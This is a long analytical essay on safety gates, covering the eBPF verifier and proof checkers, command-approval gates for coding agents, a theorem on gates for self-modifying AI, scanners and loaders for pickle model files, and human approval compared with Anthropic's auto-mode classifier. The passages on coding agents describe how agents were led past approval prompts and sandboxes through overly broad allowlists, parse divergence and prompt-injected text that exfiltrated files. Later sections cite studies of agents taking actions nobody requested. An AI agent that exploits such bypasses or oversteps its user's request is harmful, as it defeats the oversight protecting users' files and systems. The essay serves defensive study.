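| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

The largest group comes from step 4 of the construction. The verifier has to finish in a reasonable time, so it rejects programs with too many instructions or branches, even if they are safe. One project, which speeds up a widely used data cache, was designed as two eBPF programs but had to be split into seven. The nine verifier bugs, by contrast, are defects, and fixing them would not reduce safety.

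Jia and colleagues searched for changes related to verifier trouble and didn't count the programs that loaded without any, so the 72 changes don't give a false-block rate. They do show that false blocks make work for developers. Someone can approve a held shell command in a few seconds, but nobody can override the rejection of a kernel program. A developer has to change the program instead, which may make it harder to read and maintain.

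Rex, a system built by Jia and colleagues, drops the verifier and accepts only programs written in the safe part of the Rust language. The Rust compiler checks memory use, and a small monitor stops programs that run too long or use too much of the kernel's stack. The kernel has to trust the compiler instead of the verifier. Both systems are meant to stop accidental programming errors by users who already have full control of the machine. Neither is guaranteed to withstand a malicious author, which an agent's gate may have to do.

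### Proofs from an untrusted source

The verifier could reject fewer safe programs if it tracked how values relate to each other, but that would make it slower, more complicated, and more prone to bugs. Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, leave the verifier as it is and let someone outside the kernel supply the missing argument that a program is safe.

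When the verifier can't establish a safety condition *C* on a path where the facts *P* hold, it writes down the statement "*P* and not *C*". If that statement is impossible, the program is safe on that path. For the program with two records, the statement is

0 ≤ *s* ≤ 800 and *s* + (800 − *s*) > 800,

which no value of *s* satisfies. A separate program called a solver looks for a proof of this outside the kernel, where it can take more time and memory. The kernel only checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. Here the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

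The kernel doesn't need to trust the solver, since a wrong proof should fail the check. The safety rule also stays just as strict, because a program must still be provably safe on every path before it loads. According to Cai and colleagues, the two projects have shown that proofs can get the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

The weak point is BCF's proof checker. It has about 5,000 lines of code, and Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs in it when they tried to describe its behaviour mathematically. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were invalid, it left some proof steps unchecked, and other errors let it read or write memory that it shouldn't. The team demonstrated that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. So a change meant only to reduce false blocks opened a bypass in a gate whose basic design was sound.

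The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a proof that has been checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof shows that, whatever an attacker submits, Keel accepts a proof that a statement is impossible only if the statement is impossible. Keel may still reject a valid proof, which is inconvenient but not unsafe. In tests, it loaded the same real-world programs as BCF's checker and rejected the forgeries. Of 1,891 separate proofs, it accepted every one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall.

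Keel's guarantee applies only to the statement it receives from the verifier. If the verifier describes the program wrongly, Keel may correctly prove something irrelevant. Cai and colleagues also list the C compiler and their own description of the kernel's functions among the things a user still has to trust.

### Command gates for coding agents

Official advisories about coding agents describe failures at three of the four steps. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) concerns step 3. Early versions of Claude Code had a built-in allowlist of safe commands that was too broad. An attacker who could place text where the agent would read it could make the agent send a file's contents over the network without anyone's approval. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.

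A later advisory concerns step 2. *CVE-2026-24887 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a command-parsing error in Claude Code that let untrusted commands run without the confirmation prompt. Anthropic fixed the error in version 2.0.72.

Parsing often causes trouble because it happens twice. The gate parses the text of a command to make its decision, then passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the two parsers place the boundary between commands differently, the shell runs something other than what the gate approved. *ParseGap* (2026) calls this parse divergence. It also describes cases in which both parsers read the command the same way, but the arguments of an approved program cause a forbidden effect. In one such case, Codex's approval also switched off the sandbox that would have blocked the effect.

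A designer can avoid the first problem by executing the parsed command directly, so that no second parser processes the text. Keeping the sandbox on after approval limits the damage from the other problems.

The third advisory concerns step 4 and the code editor Cursor, which has its own agent. Before version 2.3, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, some commands built into the shell could run without approval even if they weren't on the user's allowlist, and an attacker could use them to change how trusted commands behaved. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, reports that the gap remained even when the allowlist was empty. Researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. Cursor now requires approval for anything its parser can't classify, so the user should see a prompt even if the developers have overlooked some other feature of the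 shell.

Cursor doesn't claim that the result is sound. Its *Agent Security* page describes all of the editor's run modes, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails". The mode recommended in Cursor's *Run Modes* runs allowlisted calls at once, sandboxes other shell commands where possible and sends the remaining calls to a classifier, which Cursor says can make mistakes in both directions. Users who want predictable behaviour can choose the allowlist alone, which gives the same answer every time but still depends on the parser and on what the user has listed.

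Users can also undo a sound design with one broad rule. Anthropic warns about programs designed to run other programs. A rule that allows such a program with any arguments allows every command passed to it. Naming both the outer program and the inner command in the rule fixes this.

Careful parsing does little good if step 4 is missing. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes OpenCode, which parses every shell command with a full grammar and works out which files the command would touch. But inside the project folder, it allows commands by default. It asks the user about access to files outside the folder or files that often hold passwords, and when an agent is stuck in a loop. It has no denylist of dangerous commands, no risk classifier and no operating-system sandbox. A newer version of its permission engine denies by default.

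### Scrivens's theorem on repeated decisions

A gate that checks an AI system's changes to itself may make thousands of decisions, and a single mistake can let in an unsafe version. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, argues that such a gate should verify changes rather than classify them.

Let *δ*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th change if that change is unsafe, and *a*ₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the *δ*ₙ to have a finite sum over an endless series of changes, so that the risk stays bounded, and the *a*ₙ to have an infinite sum, so that the system never stops improving. The theorem is that no classifier can achieve both if safe and unsafe changes overlap enough and *δ*ₙ shrinks at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, for some constant *c* and some *p* greater than 1.

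The proof rests on a standard inequality, Hölder's, which here gives

*a*ₙ ≤ *Kδ*ₙᵝ,

where *K* and *β* depend on the overlap and *β* is less than 1. A gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must therefore become stricter about safe ones too. If *δ*ₙ is 1/*n*² and *β* is 3/4, then *a*ₙ is at most *K*/*n*^1.5. Those terms add up to about 2.6*K*, so on average the gate accepts no more than 2.6*K* safe changes, however long it runs.

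Over a limited run, the result is a tradeoff between limiting false accepts and accepting safe changes, rather than an impossibility. In one of Scrivens's examples, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. If the false-accept rates over 500 steps can total at most 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 95 of 500 safe changes. With the curves half a standard deviation apart, it accepts about four.

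The theorem depends on the overlap assumption, which requires that any group of changes that can occur among the safe ones can also occur among the unsafe ones. Under this assumption, no gate could find a region that contains safe changes and no unsafe ones. Every useful sound gate works by finding such a region, such as the changes covered by an entry on a good allowlist. The theorem applies to any rule that accepts or rejects changes, including a verifier, so a verifier can avoid the theorem's conclusion only where the assumption is false.

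The assumption is also false for some of the classifiers that Scrivens tested. The main experiments use a small neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. A fixed test labels each setting of the parameters safe or unsafe, so the two groups can overlap only for a gate that sees less than the full 240, such as the classifiers that received just 13 summary statistics. All 18 classifier setups failed Scrivens's two conditions, but the theorem doesn't explain the failures of those that saw every parameter. One of these labelled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly and still accepted many unsafe changes afterwards, which looks like the ordinary problem of too few training examples.

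The verifier works differently. It starts from a controller known to be safe, whose robot always stays at least a margin *m* from trouble. If moving the parameters by a distance *x* shifts the robot's path by at most *Lx*, every controller closer than

*r* = *m*/*L*

is also safe. The verifier accepts a change if it stays within that radius, which takes about a hundredth of a millisecond to check. With *m* = 0.326 and *L* = 44.57, the radius is about 0.0073.

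At the original step size, the verifier rejected every change, including the roughly 19% that were safe. Each random change altered every parameter by about 0.01, which moved the controller about 0.155 in total, or 21 times the radius. Scrivens then made the steps about 30 times smaller, and the verifier accepted all 500 changes. All 500 were safe, so a gate that allowed everything would have had the same record. The classifiers were tested on the larger steps, most of which were unsafe, so their results can't be fairly compared with the verifier's results on the smaller steps.

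The controller can still improve through smaller steps. Once the system nears the edge of the radius, the owner can run the full safety test on the new controller and draw a new radius around it. On a simulated robot arm, ten rounds of this moved the controller a distance of about 17 times the first radius and improved its performance. The method reduces the number of full tests but still needs one each round.

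Scrivens also drew 200 random controllers from inside the radius and found all of them safe. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of controllers drawn this way could still be unsafe. The clean sample also doesn't prove that *L* is right. Scrivens estimated *L* by measuring the effects of 300 trial changes and multiplying the largest by 2.5 for caution. Behaviour may change much faster in some direction of the 240-dimensional space than it did in any of those trials. Random samples would rarely point that way, but a system searching for better performance might. An attacker might too, though Scrivens did not study attackers. The safety test covered only a fixed set of 100 routes.

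One experiment suggests that such an estimate can be wrong. In a version of the robot-arm test with obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. That could not have happened if the radius had been correct.

For small networks, Scrivens also calculated values of *L* that are provably large enough. With these values, the guarantee holds for the tested routes, but the radius is about 13 times smaller than the one based on measured effects at 240 parameters, and about 770 times smaller at 17,408 parameters.

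There is no practical way yet to calculate such a value for a large language model, so Scrivens used estimates for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters. The safety test at each new centre was ten hostile prompts, and the model passed every time. In a second training run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was still failing at the end.

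## Loaders and scanners for AI model files

Researchers have tested both kinds of gate on the same inputs in one area, the files used to share AI models. Loading a downloaded model can run a stranger's code. Some developers have responded with scanners, which look for signs of danger, and others with restricted loaders, which permit only what is on a list.

Most of the risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name and call it. Harmless models need this to rebuild their complicated parts, but a malicious file can use it to call a function that runs any command on the computer. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model.

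Safer formats exist, such as Safetensors, which stores only a model's numerical weights. But *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models seem to use pickle less often, but many older models remain in use.

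### How scanners and loaders differ

A scanner reads a file before anyone loads it and reports whether it looks dangerous. Most scanners rely on a denylist of functions, though a few use an allowlist or both. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection for pickle models. Hugging Face runs several and shows their warnings to users.

A restricted loader replaces Python's interpreter and carries out routine instructions, but refuses to import any function not on its allowlist. PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, includes one called the weights-only loader. If a malicious file calls a function that nobody has considered, a denylist scanner passes the file but the loader stops it, because an allowlist fails closed.

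The loader also avoids parse divergence, since the same program checks and executes the file. A scanner has to predict how the framework will unpack the file. Qin and colleagues drew on earlier research to make seven malicious files with unusual packaging. The frameworks loaded all seven, but none of the three scanners tested could analyse any of them.

### PickleBall's allowlists

A single allowlist for every model will be too narrow for some libraries or too broad for others. PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, derives a separate list for each library from the library's own source code:

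1. Start with the class, or type of object, that the library expects a model file to contain.
2. If the class has its own method for rebuilding objects, allow the function that the method names, and add the types of that function's inputs to a queue.
3. Otherwise, allow the class itself, and add its subclasses and the types of its components to the queue.
4. Do the same for each class in the queue until none is left.

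PickleBall completes the list before opening an untrusted file, so the file can't influence it. There are two lists, one of things a file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For flair, a text-processing library, PickleBall permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls, although the flair models in the test used only 34 imports and 6 calls. When a file imports something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A harmless model can therefore still load if the forbidden part is leftover training data that the model never needs.

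Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model counted as loaded only if it gave the same output as without the gate.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless models stopped or flagged, of 252 |
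|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 (47.6%) | 0 (0%) |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| PickleBall | Loader | 0 (0%) | 51 (20.2%) |
| PyTorch weights-only | Loader | 0 (0%) | 95 (37.7%) |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its denylist. ModelTracer, which runs a file and monitors what it does, missed many attacks because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

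The test probably overstates how well the scanners detect attacks, because scanners had originally found 82 of the 84 malicious files. An attack that no scanner recognised had little chance of being included. The labels weren't perfect either. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 files, ran it in a sandbox and concluded that it was harmless, which would make the loaders' refusal of it a false block.

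By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3.5% after a test on 84 files with no misses. The loaders' design is better evidence than the test, because a file can't call a function that the loader refuses to import. But a flaw in the import list or in the code that enforces it could still let an attack through.

The weights-only loader's 95 false blocks all involved four libraries, and it loaded every model from the other twelve. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 models but blocked two that the weights-only loader accepted. Of PickleBall's 51 false blocks, 44 involved YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to model files and libraries using different names for the same function. If that is the whole explanation, matching the names could raise the share of harmless models that load to about 97%. Qin and colleagues instead say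 that these models rely on customised functions and on some that could be dangerous if misused. Allowing those functions would make the gate more convenient but less safe.

PickleBall's guarantee also depends on correctly inferring the types in a library's code, which is difficult in Python because types can change while a program runs. Kellas and colleagues had to adjust the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

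More seriously, an attacker might reuse permitted code by combining allowed functions or giving them unexpected inputs. Even if each of flair's 62 permitted calls is harmless in normal use, some combinations may not be. In August 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but they left open whether one was possible. PickleBall also doesn't examine a model's weights, so it would load a model that someone had trained to misbehave.

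### When users switch the loader off

Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format to see how often the weights-only loader would block users. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader would refuse under its default settings. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The 15.4% rate is lower than the 37.7% in the comparison because a fifth of the harmless models in that test came from one YOLO library, and the loader refuses all of that library's models.

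Malicious models are rare, so nearly every refusal is a false block, and a user who sees the error has little reason to suspect an attack. Users can add functions to PyTorch's allowlist, but they have to decide for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries remove that decision by turning off the restricted loader. Flair does this because its models need functions missing from the default allowlist. One flair model has more than a million downloads, and anyone who loads it in the usual way has to rely on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner marks parts of that model as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues concluded that it was harmless after reading both the model's instructions and the library's code, which few users would do before loading a model.

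A malicious flair file would load without restrictions, just as a harmless one would. A gate that stops too much ordinary work may be switched off, so recall on harmless cases affects safety as well as convenience. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models in the test, which suggests that a list fitted to the library could remove most of the reason for switching the gate off.

### Flaws in the weights-only loader

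Leaving the strict loader on didn't always protect users either. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw that let a model file run commands even with the weights-only setting on. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and was fixed in version 2.6.0. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, PyTorch's official documentation had treated the setting as safe. Users who chose it to avoid the known danger of pickle were still exposed.

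The same researcher, Ji'an Zhou, also received credit for a second flaw, which became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader didn't properly validate some of a file's instructions and data sizes, so a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. The entry lists all earlier versions as affected, so the version that stopped all 84 malicious files in the PickleBall comparison would also have had this possible bypass.

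The second flaw was in the code that enforces the allowlist, so a shorter list of functions would not necessarily have prevented it.

Other frameworks have had similar trouble. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined frameworks advertised as secure that let people share complete models in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They found six previously unknown flaws that could each let a file run arbitrary code, including some in the Keras framework's "safe mode". The users they surveyed tended to trust such settings. Some of the affected formats store models as structured data instead of pickle instructions, so switching away from pickle doesn't remove the need to check the loader.

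### DITTO's attempt to have both

DITTO, a scanner from Qin and colleagues, is designed to block far fewer safe files without missing attacks. It checks how a file uses a function, not just the function's name. For example, many YOLO models use `getattr`, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Ordinary scanners flag it because attackers can use it too. DITTO can detect that a YOLO model uses it only to fetch part of its own image detector.

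It first lets the model's usual framework unpack the file, then simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the sensitive ones. Next, it discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. Finally, a language model uses the remaining steps to classify the file as likely benign or likely malicious.

In three runs on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. That is a large improvement over the older scanners. The false-block rate also looks much better than PickleBall's 20.2%, though the two were measured on different sets of harmless files. DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners.

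The trade-off remains despite this result. With 92 malicious files, DITTO's miss rate could still be as high as about 3.2%, and repeating the test on the same files doesn't enlarge the sample. Its designers also already knew some of the files. Nine of the malicious ones, including the seven with unusual packaging, came from the team's own study of the weaknesses that DITTO was meant to fix, and the rest came from the PickleBall collection. The test shows that DITTO handles known types of attack well, but not how it would do against someone trying to invent a new one.

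DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model serves as the judge. The default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors, but with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those misses are understandable because the 24 files were demonstrations that did something harmless, such as printing a message, but DITTO instructs the judge to treat any action beyond loading the model as malicious.

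If the judge wrongly clears a file, the user loads it, so DITTO fails open on its misses. Qin and colleagues examined 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven, the judge's verdict contradicted its own reasoning, an inconsistency that could also lead it to clear a malicious file. In the other 13, the judge lacked enough information and gave the cautious verdict, malicious. The judge can mark a single action as uncertain, but it must label the whole file benign or malicious. An owner could make DITTO safer by holding any file with an uncertain action.

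An attacker can also try to influence the judge through text in the file. Qin and colleagues tried this once, in a preliminary test, and DITTO caught the attack. They accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work. DITTO's code and default judge are openly available, so an attacker could test many versions in private and publish only one that passes. A limit on blocked attempts would not help, because the owner would never see the failed versions.

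DITTO also uses PyTorch's allowlist to decide which steps are routine enough to discard. An attack that uses only permitted functions might therefore never reach the judge, just as it might get past the weights-only loader.

Letting DITTO overrule the strict loader's refusals would sharply reduce false blocks. But DITTO could also overrule the loader's correct refusals, so the combination would miss any malicious file that DITTO misses. Requiring both gates to approve a file would keep the loader's protection, along with all its false blocks.

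DITTO's false alarms would also be more noticeable in ordinary use than in the test. Almost 9% of the test files were malicious, and about 93% of DITTO's alarms were correct. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

### Files that the scanner never finished

Qin and colleagues also ran three older scanners on the same 1,051 files. PickleScan's reported miss rate was 0%, the same as DITTO's, but the error rates cover only the files each scanner managed to analyse. PickleScan failed on 18 files, and its published rates imply that eight of those were malicious.

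Let *c* be the share of malicious files that a scanner finishes, and *m* its miss rate on those. If users go ahead and load the unfinished files, the share of malicious files that get through is

1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

ModelScan finished scanning 83 of the 92 malicious files and missed seven of those, a reported miss rate of 8.4%. If unfinished files are let through, the nine it didn't finish also count as misses, which makes 16 of 92, or 17.4%. Blocking unfinished files would stop those nine, but it would also stop about 209 harmless files that ModelScan couldn't finish. The table gives the results of both policies, calculated from the published rates.

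| Scanner | Reported miss rate | Miss rate if unfinished files load | Reported false-block rate | False-block rate if unfinished files are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 17.4% | 4.9% | 25.7% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 8.7% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 10.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

For each scanner, an owner has to accept either the corrected miss rate or the corrected false-block rate. ModelScan can't have both a miss rate of 8.4% and a false-block rate of 4.9% in use, because both figures leave out the files the scanner gave no answer for. For PickleScan, blocking unfinished files is clearly better because it removes all the observed misses and adds only about ten false blocks.

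Attackers can also cause this fault on purpose. Packaging that reliably prevents a scanner from finishing makes *c* zero for their files, whatever it was in the test. Files without a result are common enough for this to matter. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in recent repositories, 685 had no valid scan result on Hugging Face.

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap when they tested three scanners on 70 malicious and 65 harmless artificial files. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 files, but every verdict was right, so its precision and recall on those files were both 100%. It reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious files. If users loaded those, ModelScan would stop only 22 of the 70, or 31%. The files were designed to test the tools and don't represent what people usually download, so the gap in ordinary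 use may be smaller. Lan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a scanner reaches a verdict alongside how often it is right.

Using ModelAudit as a fallback scanner gave the same results as blocking every file that ModelScan didn't finish scanning. ModelAudit flagged all 48 of the malicious files in that group, but also all 20 of the harmless ones.

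## Human approval compared with an imperfect classifier

A gate that fails closed sends its hard cases to a backstop, which for most coding agents is a person trying to get other work done. If the gate holds too many commands, that person may start approving them without reading them, write a rule that approves nearly everything, or switch the gate off, as some libraries did with PyTorch's strict loader. The system as a whole then fails open, even though the gate's own rules still fail closed.

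Switching off does the most damage. Suppose that gate L is off in a share *s* of sessions, that dangerous commands are equally common in every session, and that the reviewer catches a share *b* of the dangerous commands L holds. Out of 100 dangerous commands, the number that run is

100*s* + 20(1 − *s*)(1 − *b*).

If 5% of sessions have gate L turned off, five dangerous commands run even with a perfect reviewer. That is as many as run under gate H when everyone leaves it on. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started without permission prompts. At that rate, at least 25 dangerous commands would run under L.

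### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit or fatigue.

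Many users let agents run almost any command without approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a programming language's interpreter with any arguments, which in practice permits almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users allowed every command that began with "python".

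*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. People write such reports only after something goes wrong, so the counts don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

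There is also some evidence that individual reviewers become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which counts against the explanation that the agents got better. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Code review is more deliberate than answering a prompt, so the effect may not be the same size for prompts.

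*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A guard that escalates 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that escalates five, because the routine escalations use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. Gate L is an extreme case. Of the 10,000 commands in its example, it holds 3,980, of which only 20 are dangerous.

Letting users write rules in advance may not help much. Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The third group chose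 "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They let through 148 unrequested actions, 133 of them by approving a prompt.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to take the person out of most of these decisions. In the March 2026 design, read-only tools, actions that match a user's allow rules, and edits inside the project folder all run without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including the launch of subagents, which take on part of the task.

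Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Otherwise, rules that people wrote to avoid prompts would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that they can let a command with a destructive argument run without the classifier checking it. The `classifyAllShell` setting removes most of this risk by suspending all allow rules for shell commands, but it adds a short delay to each command.

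The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Neither stage receives the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of a web page it has read, so an attacker can't use that page to address the classifier directly. But this also means the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

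When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Most false blocks therefore lead to one retry instead of interrupting the user, which is a large part of why users tolerate the gate. The system returns to prompting the user after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, but isolated mistakes should hardly ever trigger this. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, three given actions in a row would all be falsely blocked about once in 16 million tries, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. A return to prompts therefore usually indicates a recurring problem, such as an agent repeatedly attempting a forbidden step or a classifier that lacks information about which servers belong to the company.

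The person who answers that prompt can undo the protection with one click, because approving the action resumes auto mode. These prompts are rare and follow several refusals, so people may read them more carefully than routine ones, but Anthropic hasn't published data on whether they do.

### What the second stage costs

The classifier's error rates given earlier are for both stages together. Anthropic also measured the first stage alone on the same three sets of actions.

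| | False blocks, ordinary traffic | Misses, real oversteps | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can't lower the miss rate. It releases about 95% of the false blocks, along with roughly 11% of the real oversteps the first stage caught. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is as uncertain as the 17%, since both come from the same 52 actions. Because 6.6% of 52 is about 3.4, not a whole number, Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

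In the example traffic of 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about 8,490 harmless commands. Adding the second stage reduces that to 400 but lets about ten more dangerous commands run, or roughly 780 fewer false blocks for each extra miss. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm per incident and on what users would do if the gate stopped 8.5% of their harmless commands. If 11% or more of users switched it off, all the dangerous commands in their sessions would run, and the first stage alone would be less safe overall than the two stages together.

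Anthropic describes the 17% as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The size of the second group was an open question in March.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do a coding exercise in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

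The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 of the commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
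|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both auto mode and a tester, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Adding a person who reviews every command would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, so if their errors were independent of auto mode's, they would be expected to catch about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only six. Perhaps commands that a model misclassifies as harmless tend to look harmless to people too.

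Testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and at least one of its staff had already reached a conclusion. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that the month before publication, Cat Wu of Anthropic described the risks from prompt injection and data theft as far lower under auto mode than with an average human reviewer.

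The testers probably performed worse than they would at work. They had no code of their own to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The planted command was unrelated to the work in progress, which may have made it easier for the classifier to catch, since the classifier mainly checks whether the user asked for the action. The test also left out the vague requests that cause most of the classifier's known misses.

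Anthropic also did not report how often testers rejected harmless commands. Someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have scored about 14%. Real users reject only 3% of prompts, which suggests the testers noticed something, but the two groups aren't directly comparable.

People scored much better in Yan's experiment. The published figures imply that participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while the model's review blocked about 54%. The margins of error on the study's other comparisons were around 12 percentage points either way, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. These participants saw only 18 prompts, seven of which were for actions they should have refused. Reviewers who expect to find something every few prompts can stay alert more easily than reviewers at gate L, where 198 of every 199 held commands are harmless.

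Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

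These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anyone who follows that advice does their riskiest work in manual sessions, so some of the gap may come from the work rather than the reviewer. The gap is in the same direction as the one in the experiment, but its size is weak evidence.

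### Gate L with a real backstop

L holds 20 dangerous commands for a reviewer, and the earlier comparison of H and L left open how many the reviewer would catch. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, about 17 run. H lets five run when nobody uses a known bypass and 24 when a fifth of attempts use one. L therefore lets through more than three times as many dangerous commands as H when nobody uses the bypass, and is safer only when more than about 13% of attempts use it.

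The table applies other measured catch rates to the same 20 held commands.

| Backstop | Share caught | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Person, Yan's experiment | 60% | 8 |
| Person, Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 17 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19 |
| Classifier, planted commands | 89% | 2 |
| Classifier, 52 real oversteps | 83% | 3 |

None of these tests used cases that a denylist had already missed. Such cases are probably harder than average, so all the catch rates may be too high. Even so, both groups of people caught far less than the 75% that L needs from its reviewer to match H in ordinary traffic.

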